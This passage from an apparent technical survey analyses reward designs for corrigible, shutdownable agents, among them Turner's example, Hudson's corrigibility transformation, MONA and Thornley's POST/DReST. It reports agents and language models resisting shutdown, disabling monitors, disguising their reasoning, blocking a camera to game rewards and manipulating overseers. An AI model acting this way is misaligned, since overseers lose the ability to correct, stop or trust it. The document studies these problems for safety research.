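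This result doesn't hold even in the easy direction of translation, from per-step rewards to history-based utilities. Replacing a per-step reward with its return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but an algorithm that receives only the total for each run cannot exclude the interruptions. This kind of safety claim is about the learning algorithm, so anyone who switches from step-by-step updates to whole-run scores has to establish it again.

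The guarantee also depends on the interruption being a substituted action. If operators carry the robot indoors or remove its battery, they change the environment, and Q-learning will learn to avoid that like any other bad outcome. An agent that ignores interruptions also doesn't prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to make an agent tidy up before a shutdown scheduled for 2 a.m. Langlois and Everitt note that the algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage that the agent does to its own ability to act.

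## Translating corrigibility by penalties, one-step goals and ranked goals

Compensation leaves an agent indifferent to whether its stop button is pressed, so it may interfere with the button for even a tiny gain. A designer might prefer to give the agent a definite reason to accept correction. Researchers have tried penalizing it for resisting, limiting its goal to the current step, and ranking obedience above its other goals.

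### Turner's ten-step example

Alex Turner's impossibility result concerns an agent that runs for ten steps and receives a reward only for where it ends up. The agent starts in B, one of three places, A, B and C. At the first step it can move left, stay, move right or choose "disable". If it chooses "disable", it stays in B for that step and can then move freely until the end. If it chooses anything else, the operators replace its policy with one that takes it to a place they have chosen, such as A.

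Turner calls the agent *weakly* corrigible to the new policy if at least one optimal policy accepts the correction, and *strictly* corrigible if every optimal policy does. Suppose the reward depends only on the final place. An agent that disables correction can reach any of the three places, so it can always do at least as well as an agent that accepts correction and is sent to A. The agent is therefore never strictly corrigible. It can be weakly corrigible to all three destinations only if they have equal rewards, in which case it has no goal.

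The reward might also depend on whether the operators corrected the agent. If correction leads to A, the agent can end up corrected in A, or uncorrected in A, B or C. Accepting correction is strictly best only if "corrected in A" has a higher reward than the other three endings. For any reward function, this is true for at most a quarter of the ways to rearrange its values among the four endings. With n places, the share is at most 1/(n + 1).

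A designer can still choose a reward from that minority. If every corrected ending has a higher reward than every uncorrected one, the agent strictly accepts all three corrections. But in an environment where the operators correct the agent only if it provokes them, the same agent provokes them. So any reward on these endings that makes the agent strictly accept every correction also gives it a reason to cause one.

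A contributor to the discussion of Turner's example proposed a utility over histories that mostly solves the problem:

U(h) = 0 if the agent ever chose "disable", and R(last place) otherwise,

where R is positive everywhere. Suppose R is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. If correction leads to A, accepting gives 0.2 and disabling gives 0. If the operators leave the agent alone, it goes to C and gets 1, so it has no reason to seek correction.

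This works because U distinguishes an agent that disabled correction from one that nobody tried to correct, though both count as "uncorrected". If the state includes one more bit recording whether the agent ever chose "disable", a reward on the final state can reproduce U exactly. Turner's result therefore depends on what the final state records.

The utility U relies on Turner's assumption that the agent can't influence which correction the operators make. U doesn't count persuasion as disabling, so an agent that could persuade the operators to send it to C instead of A would gain 0.8.

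A small positive R is also a weak deterrent when results are uncertain. Suppose the agent can tamper with its radio, which always prevents the correction to A but counts as "disable" only half the time. Tampering has an expected utility of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for accepting the correction. Adding 99 to every value of R fixes this, because accepting then gives 99.2 and tampering gives 50. Adding a constant to a utility normally doesn't change the agent's choices, but here the constant applies only to histories without "disable", so the agent loses more utility by disabling.

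### Summing the reward over all ten steps

Turner left open what would change if the agent received a reward at every step, but suspected that the main benefit would be being able to penalise "disable" directly. The calculation supports this.

Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for its place at each of the nine steps after its first choice. Disabling then has a small disadvantage, because the agent spends one of those steps in B. If A is worth 1 and the other places 0, an agent facing correction to A gets 9 by moving there at once and 8 by disabling, so it strictly prefers to accept correction.

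However, it can't strictly accept a correction to B. Let b be the reward for B and m the highest of the three rewards. If the agent accepts, it can spend one step in the best place before the new policy takes it to B, for a total reward of m + 8b. If it disables, it spends one step in B and eight in the best place, for b + 8m. Since m ≥ b, disabling is always at least as good. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 0.9m + 4.61b and 0.9b + 4.61m, so the conclusion is the same. Adding reward for every step after a correction would again give the agent a reason to provoke one.

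A charge k for choosing "disable" works better. Over nine steps, disabling can gain the agent at most 9, so any k above 9 makes accepting strictly better, whatever the correction. With discounting, the charge has to exceed

γ + γ² + … + γ⁹ = γ(1 − γ⁹)/(1 − γ),

which is about 5.51 at γ = 0.9. The same charge is enough if the agent disables correction later, because fewer steps remain.

| Discount factor | 9 steps left | 99 steps left | Endless run |
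|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.51 | 9.00 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 8.56 | 62.4 | 99 |
| 1 | 9 | 99 | no finite charge is enough |

The agent receives the penalty when it acts, so applying the penalty requires no memory of earlier steps. If the designer instead applied the penalty at the last step, nine steps later, it would have to exceed 14.2 at γ = 0.9.

Under both the penalty and the history utility, the agent shouldn't disable correction, but the two don't rank all policies alike. The history utility gives 0 to every history that includes "disable", while under the penalty, disabling and then going to the best place is better than disabling and then going to the worst. This could matter in training, where some imperfect policies disable correction.

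### Ways of blocking that nobody listed

A penalty on "disable" applies only to the action with that name. Suppose C is worth 1, A is worth 0, and correction leads to A. If the agent can spend one step locking the operators out and then move freely, it can earn nearly as much as it would by disabling, and it avoids the penalty. Turner calls a penalty on "disable" a hacky prohibition, not a deep solution.

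*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a clearer example. A robot has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It can refuse the request, or first make a detour to press a button that prevents requests. If the designer penalises refusal, the robot takes the detour. If the designer rewards shutting down, the robot goes back over the tile to trigger a request. Penalising both refusal and the button works in this small grid. In a richer environment, there may be too many ways to block a request for the designer to list them all, and the agent may find one that was missed.

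### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's solution is to make one way of avoiding correction free, so that the agent has no reason to pay for any other, and then to make that one slightly worse than accepting. The transformation takes an old goal, consisting of a reward and a discount factor, and builds a new one:

1. Give every action two versions, one that refuses any update sent during the step and one that accepts it. Refusing costs nothing.
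2. Calculate Q(s, a₀), the return under the old goal if the agent takes action a in state s, refuses updates during that step, and keeps pursuing the old goal afterwards.
3. Pay the agent this amount for action a whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus δ if it accepts.
4. Set the discount factor to 0, and pay the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it carries the action out.

The new reward is therefore Q(s, a₀) + δ for accepting and Q(s, a₀) for refusing. Suppose the robot's direct route is worth 8 under the old goal, the detour is worth 7, and crossing the tile triggers a request half the time. With δ = 0.5, the values are:

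| Action | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Direct route, accept | 4 | 8.5 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 7 | 7 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 7 | 7.5 |

Without free refusal, the robot would choose between 4 and 7 and press the button. Setting the discount factor to 0 wouldn't help by itself, because Q already includes the future. With free refusal, the detour only wastes time, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing.

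The agent receives the bonus for choosing the accepting version of an action whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. Errors in estimating Q also do less harm than errors in Holtman's compensation term, because they change the value of both versions equally and accepting stays better by δ. A large enough error could still make the detour look better than the direct route.

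The agent also has no reason to control its later choices. With a discount factor of 0, it ignores rewards after the current step, so it won't give up reward now to disable a button that it would later obey.

The new reward depends on the environment's transition probabilities, because Q does. The designer can also build the reward from a utility over whole finite histories, by replacing Q with the expected utility given the history so far, the action and a refusal. The state then has to record whatever parts of the history this expectation depends on.

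### What Hudson proves

Hudson calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would stay the same if the goal were certain to survive updates sent through designated channels. The main theorem is that the transformation makes every *basic* goal corrigible. A goal is basic if its reward doesn't depend on which goal the agent has, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that values keeping its present goal for its own sake.

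Under the theorem, some optimal policy for the new goal also earns the same expected reward under the old goal, until the first update request, as an optimal policy for the old goal does. This part of the theorem requires an action to have the same effects on the rest of the world whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that the goal persists. Holtman's device, which detects an agent's reward function and sabotages that agent's cars, violates this condition. Hudson expects most real violations to favour the new goal, because people are more likely to cooperate with a corrigible agent.

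Operators may want to be able to stop an action halfway through without this possibility affecting which action the agent chooses. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, a goal has this property only if its discount factor is 0 and its reward depends on just the current state and action. A whole-history utility that the agent maximises directly doesn't have this property.

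The theorem leaves some familiar gaps. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the agent may still prevent updates if it loses nothing by doing so, and recommends designing the update system so that the agent loses at least a little value by disrupting it. If pressing the button saved the robot time and made the detour worth 8.1 instead of 7, the robot would press it. The goal would still count as corrigible, because the robot would press the button to save time even if updates couldn't change its goal. Carey's agent had a similar weakness when it could reuse the parts of its stop button.

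Hudson extends the transformation to sub-agents by letting the agent refuse updates to agents it creates, and by adding a large penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible. The proof assumes that the designer knows which actions create incorrigible agents, so the problem of listing returns. For now, Hudson suggests approximating these actions with those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

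### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson's first experiment added a second tile to the shutdown grid. One tile sent requests through a designated channel and the other through an undesignated one. Each tile triggered shutdown 90 per cent of the time unless the agent disabled it. The table shows averages over 64 training runs, with both tiles active during testing.

| Training setup | Accepted a designated request | Pressed the button that prevents designated requests |
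|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Agent can't refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 3% |

When the designer made it impossible only to refuse, most agents learned to press the button instead. The agent with the transformed goal came close to the maximum of 90 per cent, and it reached the target in every run in which the designated tile was off.

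The comparison with large shutdown rewards is less informative. Agents trained with those rewards got 128 for shutting down on request and 32 for reaching the target, so an optimal agent would have accepted the request. They mostly refused, probably because they had started by imitating routes in which the agent refused and then had only 1,024 episodes to learn to accept. The result therefore shows only that the transformed reward was easier to learn from.

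In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, transformed agents accepted 98 per cent of the updates, compared with 5 per cent for standard agents. Agents that couldn't refuse an update avoided the fruit that triggered it, picking an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for updates did nearly as well as transformed agents when fruit was plentiful, but when it was scarce they accepted 74 per cent of updates, compared with 95 per cent for transformed agents. Agents with the update reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for one that would trigger an update.

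The third experiment used three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on 64 programming problems that they could solve only by cheating on the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected cheating. When the prompt offered a command to disable the monitor, the models used it 73 per cent of the time on average and tried to disguise their reasoning 17 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, these rates fell to 1 and 0.1 per cent. The models still cheated about 90 per cent of the time.

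This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. They could have disabled it less often just because they were following that instruction. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since the prompt didn't forbid it, but nearly all of the disguising came from one model, Kimi-K2.5. Hudson leaves training a language model on the transformed reward to future work.

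### Using a person's approval instead

Any optimal policy for a discounted return is also optimal for a one-step reward equal to Q, the best return the agent can expect after each action. An agent with a discount factor of 0 can therefore still follow long and harmful plans, depending on where the estimate of the future in its reward comes from.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the estimate from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and it trains an agent to maximise

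immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

at each step, with no credit for later rewards. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

In one test of MONA, an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera is supposed to end the run after the first box, but the agent can block its view and push in two boxes. Suppose the intended plan takes 5 steps, for a total reward of 0.95, while the plan that blocks the camera takes 12, for a total of 1.88. Ignoring discounting, Hudson's transformation would give a reward of 1.88 + δ for the first step of the blocking plan, because it preserves which plans are best under the old goal. An overseer who sees no good reason to block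 the camera would give that step low approval, so an agent trained with MONA wouldn't learn the plan.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the published results for a neural-network agent to confirm this contrast. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the blocked camera in 91.5 per cent of runs and did the intended task in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, it never exploited the camera and did the intended task in 99.9 per cent of runs.

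Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action. This removes the usual reason to avoid shutdown, which is to keep earning rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, and it may block a stop button if the overseer approves of doing so. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step.

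The approval has to come from the overseer's prediction, not from what happens afterwards. In another test, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to grant the loan. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the artificial data. When approval depended on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. It didn't learn to do this when approval depended on an overseer's judgement of the summary.

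An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the harm these systems could do is still limited. A compromise is to let the agent optimise over a few steps, but in the camera test a longer horizon made exploitation more likely.

Approval from a learned model may also be too poor a signal to teach the task. The best agent Heath trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have been competent enough to find the exploit.

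### Five goals in order

Another way to protect corrigibility is to rank it above performance. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines five goals, with the most important first:

1. *Deference*: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access*: a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
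3. *Truthfulness*: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact*: a penalty, adapted from attainable utility preservation, for changing a set of other measures relative to doing nothing in this step.
5. *Task performance*: a score between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. Nayebi proves that, under the best policy for a one-round game, the agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has the least possible impact, and considers the task only after meeting these four goals.

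Nayebi motivates the five goals with a proof that no single reward can meet all the desiderata for corrigibility in environments where, among other things, an agent can replace its future rewards with a higher constant. The weighted sum of the goals is also a single number, and Nayebi credits the gaps between the weights with avoiding the problem. But it seems just as important that the sum applies a fixed formula to the agent's actions and beliefs, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the rewards it receives.

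### When weights can replace a strict order

As with obedience and performance earlier, weights can replace a strict ranking of goals only if the smallest weighted loss on a higher goal exceeds any possible gain on the goals below it.

If switch access has a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1, lowering the chance that the switch works by 0.001 reduces the agent's total score by only 0.1, so the agent would do it for a task gain of 1.

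Deference and truthfulness avoid this problem because each violation costs the full 2 points. Penalties for impact can be much smaller, so Nayebi's conditions include c_min, the smallest non-zero penalty for impact, written as a negative number:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

If B and the task weight are both 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, the low-impact weight must be above 20 and the deference weight above 31. If the smallest penalty is instead 0.001, those weights must be above 2,000 and 3,001.

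None of these conditions sets a minimum gap for α₂, the weight on switch access. In the one-round game, Nayebi's proof assumes that waiting for approval never damages the switch, so an agent can damage it only by acting without approval, which lowers its utility by 2α₁. The agent therefore never faces the trade of 0.001 for a task gain of 1.

Outside that model, a person might approve an action without noticing that it makes the switch slightly less reliable. Only the low-impact goal could then protect the switch, and only if switch access is among its measures. The penalty is the average over those measures, so with ten of them, a loss of 0.001 in switch access alone becomes a penalty of 0.0001, and α₄ would have to be above 20,000.

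Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to a multiple of some minimum size. With a minimum of 0.1, a penalty of 0.001 counts as 0.1, and a weight above 20 is enough again. Rounding works only if the penalty is calculated from the agent's beliefs. If the designer instead penalized the agent only when the switch actually failed, a failure with probability 0.001 would carry an expected penalty of 0.1 at a weight of 100, and rounding the penalty for an actual failure wouldn't change that.

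Rounding also removes differences between penalties that a strict order would preserve. If every useful action has some impact, penalties of 0.001 and 0.09 both round up to 0.1, and the agent chooses between those actions by task performance alone. Nayebi also suggests ignoring penalties up to a threshold and subtracting the threshold from larger ones, but this still produces tiny penalties just above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, a penalty of 0.0101 becomes 0.0001.

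Larger weights don't help if the agent has to learn the scores, because they magnify errors too. If the agent's estimate of the low-impact score can be wrong by e, Nayebi's bound on the probability of a high-impact action is at least 4α₄e divided by a margin, and that margin is less than α₄ times the smallest penalty, |c_min|. The weight α₄ cancels, so the bound is below 1 only if e is less than a quarter of the smallest penalty. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.00025.

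### From one round to many

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds by adding up the discounted weighted scores. The proof compares the agent's loss from a violation in one round with an upper bound on its gain in later rounds, which is

2B_max · γ/(1 − γ),

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is a bound on the size of the score in any one round, whether positive or negative. The theorem assumes that the margins protecting deference, truthfulness and low impact all exceed this amount.

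This assumption can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 0.1. The margin for low impact is less than α₄. The required order and gaps make α₁ larger than 1.5α₄, and α₂ and α₃ are each larger than α₄, so B_max is larger than 4.5α₄. The assumption therefore requires 9γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which gives the bound on γ. Reducing all the weights in proportion doesn't help, because it also reduces the margins.

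With γ that low, the bound on failure over many rounds is also loose. It multiplies the learning and planning errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For ten rounds, this factor is more than a billion. Nayebi's lower bound on the net benefit to people can never guarantee a positive benefit, because it includes the term g − B, where g is the worst expected task score in any round and can't exceed B.

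These limits don't prove that an agent with a higher discount factor would misbehave, but adding up the deference score over rounds does give it a new incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, which satisfy the one-round conditions when B = 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.1. The agent scores 34 for waiting in each round. If it scores 0 for deference once someone has switched it off, as Nayebi's definition seems to imply, it loses these future scores. At γ = 0.9, their discounted total over a long run is 34 × 9 = 306. Lowering the chance of shutdown by one percentage point then adds about 3.1 to the agent's expected score, while an impact penalty of 0.1, weighted by 21, subtracts only 2.1. The agent could therefore raise its score by choosing true statements that make the human less likely to switch it off.

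Scoring deference as 0 for waiting and −2 for acting without approval would subtract 1 from the deference score of all three moves. In a single round, this doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Over many rounds, it removes one reason to keep running, because a running agent no longer earns deference points that a switched-off agent would miss. The task score may still give the agent a reason to keep running.

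## Translating indifference to how long a history lasts

An agent whose task score adds up over time usually scores more in a longer run, so it has a reason to put off shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes removing that reason by training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. The condition is called *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST, and has two parts:

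- The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length.
- The agent has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

A history's length is the number of steps before the agent shuts down. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work a short shift or a long one. Under POST, it can prefer moving 2 crates to moving 1 in a short shift, and moving 6 to moving 5 in a long shift. But it has to choose at random between moving 2 crates in a short shift and 6 in a long one, even if the 6 becomes 500.

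### The theorem behind the proposal

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates one of them. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The theorem has six premises:

- *Menu-independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
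- *Transitivity*: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- *Monotonicity*: a higher chance of the better of two prospects is better.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries*: moving probability between two equally good prospects changes nothing.
- *Backward induction*: the agent predicts its later choices and uses them to work out where each present action leads.
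- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation*: the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button.

Such an agent reliably prevents a press if it expects more value without one, and reliably causes a press if it expects more value after one. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. If the chance of a press is 0.5 when the agent leaves the button alone, 0.1 when it interferes and 0.9 when it presses the button itself, the three actions are worth 7, 9.4 and 4.6 respectively.

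Indifference to attempted button manipulation means that the agent's preferences can't depend on whether it tried to manipulate the button. A utility of 0 for every history that includes "disable" and a per-step penalty for disabling both violate this premise, so the theorem doesn't rule out either objective. With a penalty of 3, interfering is worth only 6.4 and the agent leaves the button alone. The theorem does apply to a per-step reward that depends only on states, if no later state records the attempt.

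Thornley expects that it will be hard to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it avoids one by satisfying the user.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between the two prospects. But if the agent's preferences are *complete*, it lacks a preference only when two options tie exactly. If 2 crates in a short shift tied with 6 in a long one, one more crate in either shift would break the tie, and the agent would again have a reason to influence the button. POST avoids this by making preferences incomplete.

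### Why no utility or reward expresses POST

The robot can choose s (2 crates, short shift), l (5 crates, long shift) or l⁺ (6 crates, long shift). To represent POST, a utility function U would need U(s) = U(l) and U(s) = U(l⁺), but also U(l⁺) > U(l), which is impossible. Since no utility function over whole histories can represent POST, no per-step reward can either, however much of the history it depends on.

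Preferences like these are coherent. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. A designer can represent POST with a separate utility function for each length and no rule for comparing utilities across lengths.

Incomplete preferences create a risk of bad trades. The robot might swap "2 crates, short" for "6 crates, long", and then swap that for "1 crate, short". It has no preference between the two options at each swap, but it ends up worse off. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it, as with the resolute policies for agents with inconsistent discounting. The robot then has to remember that it gave up 2 crates, so a stationary policy isn't enough unless the state records the swap.

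### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between guaranteed lengths. Whatever the agent does, it assigns some probability to each possible shutdown time, so its choices are between lotteries that all include the same lengths.

The argument then depends mainly on a further assumption, that an agent with no preference between two things won't give anything up to change the odds between them. For example, someone happy to let a wheel pick their ice cream wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. From this assumption and a version of POST for lotteries, Thornley derives a condition called *Neutrality*. If two lotteries include the same lengths, and one is at least as good at every length and better at some length, the agent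 always chooses the better one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent that values only paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

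An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent allows shutdown, because 1 is more than 0 and 3 is more than 2.

No whole-history utility can express Neutrality in general, even though Neutrality involves no random choices. Suppose some such utility U could. A lottery between "1 crate, short" and "501 crates, long" is better at each length than one between "0 crates, short" and "500 crates, long", so the robot must prefer it whatever probabilities each lottery gives the two lengths. If the better lottery is almost certainly short and the worse one almost certainly long, this requires U(1, short) ≥ U(500, long). Now compare a lottery between "3, short" and "500, long" with a worse one between "2, short" and "499, long". If the better lottery is almost certainly long and the worse one almost certainly short, the same reasoning gives U(500, long) ≥ U(2, short). Together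 these imply U(1, short) ≥ U(2, short), which contradicts the robot's preference for 2 crates over 1.

With further conditions, Thornley derives a stronger version called *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises

Σ u(X | l), summed over the possible lengths l.

Here u(X | l) is the expected utility of lottery X if the history has length l. The formula is ordinary expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths removed. In the table, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent acts as if its actions could not affect when it will shut down.

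Like Hudson's transformation, this gives no protection when the agent loses nothing by resisting shutdown. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its only stop button because that is the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

### Memory for the reward but not for the agent

To train an agent to satisfy POST, the designer needs a reward that makes choosing randomly between lengths strictly best. No Markov reward can do this, just as none can make random play uniquely best in rock-paper-scissors. If the best short run and the best long run earn the same reward, every split between them is equally good, so the reward doesn't push training towards an even split.

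Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a solution called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment. In episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

and every other action earns 0. The terms are:

- λ, a constant between 0 and 1, separate from the discount factor γ;
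- a, the number of earlier episodes in the series in which the agent chose the same length;
- k, the number of available lengths;
- m, the highest total coin value, discounted by γ, that the agent could collect at the chosen length.

Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same before the λ factor applies. That factor then lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more often than average, and raises it for one it has neglected. For two lengths, λ = 0.9 and an agent that always collects the most it can, four episodes give these rewards:

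| Lengths chosen | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, short, short, short | 1 | 0.949 | 0.9 | 0.854 | 3.70 |
| short, short, short, long | 1 | 0.949 | 0.9 | 1.171 | 4.02 |
| short, long, short, long | 1 | 1.054 | 1 | 1.054 | 4.11 |
| short, short, long, long | 1 | 0.949 | 1.111 | 1.054 | 4.11 |

In the second episode, for example, a repeat has a = 1 and earns 0.9^(1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.949, while a switch has a = 0 and earns 0.9^(−1/2) ≈ 1.054.

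An agent that could remember its earlier choices would follow a fixed plan, such as short, long, short, long, instead of randomizing, so the trainer has to hide the record of those choices from the agent. Without the record, the agent has to choose the long run with the same probability p in every episode. Its expected total is 3.70 if p is 0 and 3.81 if p is 0.1, and it reaches its maximum of 4.01 when p is 0.5.

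With a reward machine, the agent's policy takes the machine's record as an input. In DReST, the reward depends on a record that the policy must not depend on. An agent that carried information from one training episode to the next could earn the full reward while always knowing which length it would choose, so anyone using DReST should check that the agent can't do this.

### Two scores and a first test

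Thornley and colleagues measure the two parts of POST separately. A policy's Neutrality score is the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the policy results in length l. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 bit, a 90/10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. This score measures randomness between lengths, whereas the condition called Neutrality rules out paying to change them.

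The Usefulness score is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

Σ P(l) · E[C | l] / max E[C | l],

where C is the discounted value of the coins collected and the maximum is over all policies. An agent that collects the best coin in every short run and the best coin in every long run scores 1, however often it chooses each.

The paper's main test used a small grid in which an episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed a shutdown-delay button. The agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a four-step episode and one worth 3 in an eight-step one. Ten agents trained with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, for 131,072 episodes each. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the better coin available in either case. They learned to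 collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

In a real task, the designer may not know m. Thornley and colleagues therefore left out the division and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100 while the other stayed at 1. With λ = 0.9, the Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89/11, so a rough estimate of m keeps the choice random but not necessarily close to even.

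A lower λ allows for larger errors in m but can make the rewards extreme. At λ = 0.5, if an agent has chosen the short run 63 times in a row, its reward for a first long run is multiplied by about 3 billion.

### Neural networks and language models

These first agents learned a separate table of choices for each grid, so the results couldn't show whether POST carries over to new situations. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 not used in training. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, with series of 32 episodes and five training runs per setting.

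| Training | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality score, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

If an agent split its choices the same way in every grid, a Neutrality score of 0.75 would mean a split of about 79/21. The DReST agents were also more useful than ordinary agents in new grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice keeps the agents from memorising the training grids, but they didn't test this.

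They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose anything worse. A model trained with an ordinary reward chose the best long run every time.

A more direct safety test let the models influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. In one prompt, a model that didn't interfere had a 0.9 chance of an early shutdown with 21 coins and a 0.1 chance of a late one with 46. Interfering changed the chances to 0.25 and 0.75, but cut the coins to 8 and 30. This raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5, even though the model got fewer coins at either length. The ordinary model interfered in 91 per cent of prompts and the DReST model in 47 per cent. A neutral agent would never interfere. The DReST model's result is weak evidence of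 Neutrality, because a model that had merely learned to choose between two options at random would interfere about half the time.

A later version of the study, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, provides better evidence. It tested two larger models on 500 prompts in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. The models had trained only on choices with certain outcomes, so these prompts were a new kind of problem.

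| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after DReST | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

Random choice alone would have moved both models towards 50 per cent, but both ended well below it. But an agent that gives something up to delay its shutdown 30 per cent of the time isn't neutral. Both were also compared with the original models rather than with models given the same amount of training on an ordinary reward, so some of the change may come from fine-tuning in general.

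Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen favoured it, as a neutral agent should. Llama remained reluctant, which looks more like a general aversion to influencing shutdown. That aversion might be welcome, but it doesn't follow from the argument from POST.

### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects that indifference to length makes an agent give up too much. In a grid where episodes last two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three, a DReST agent presses it half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. If the short run offers 1 coin and the long run 100, the agent averages 50.5 coins instead of 100, yet its Usefulness score is a perfect 1. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay taxes because they would be richer for not paying, whether or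 not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

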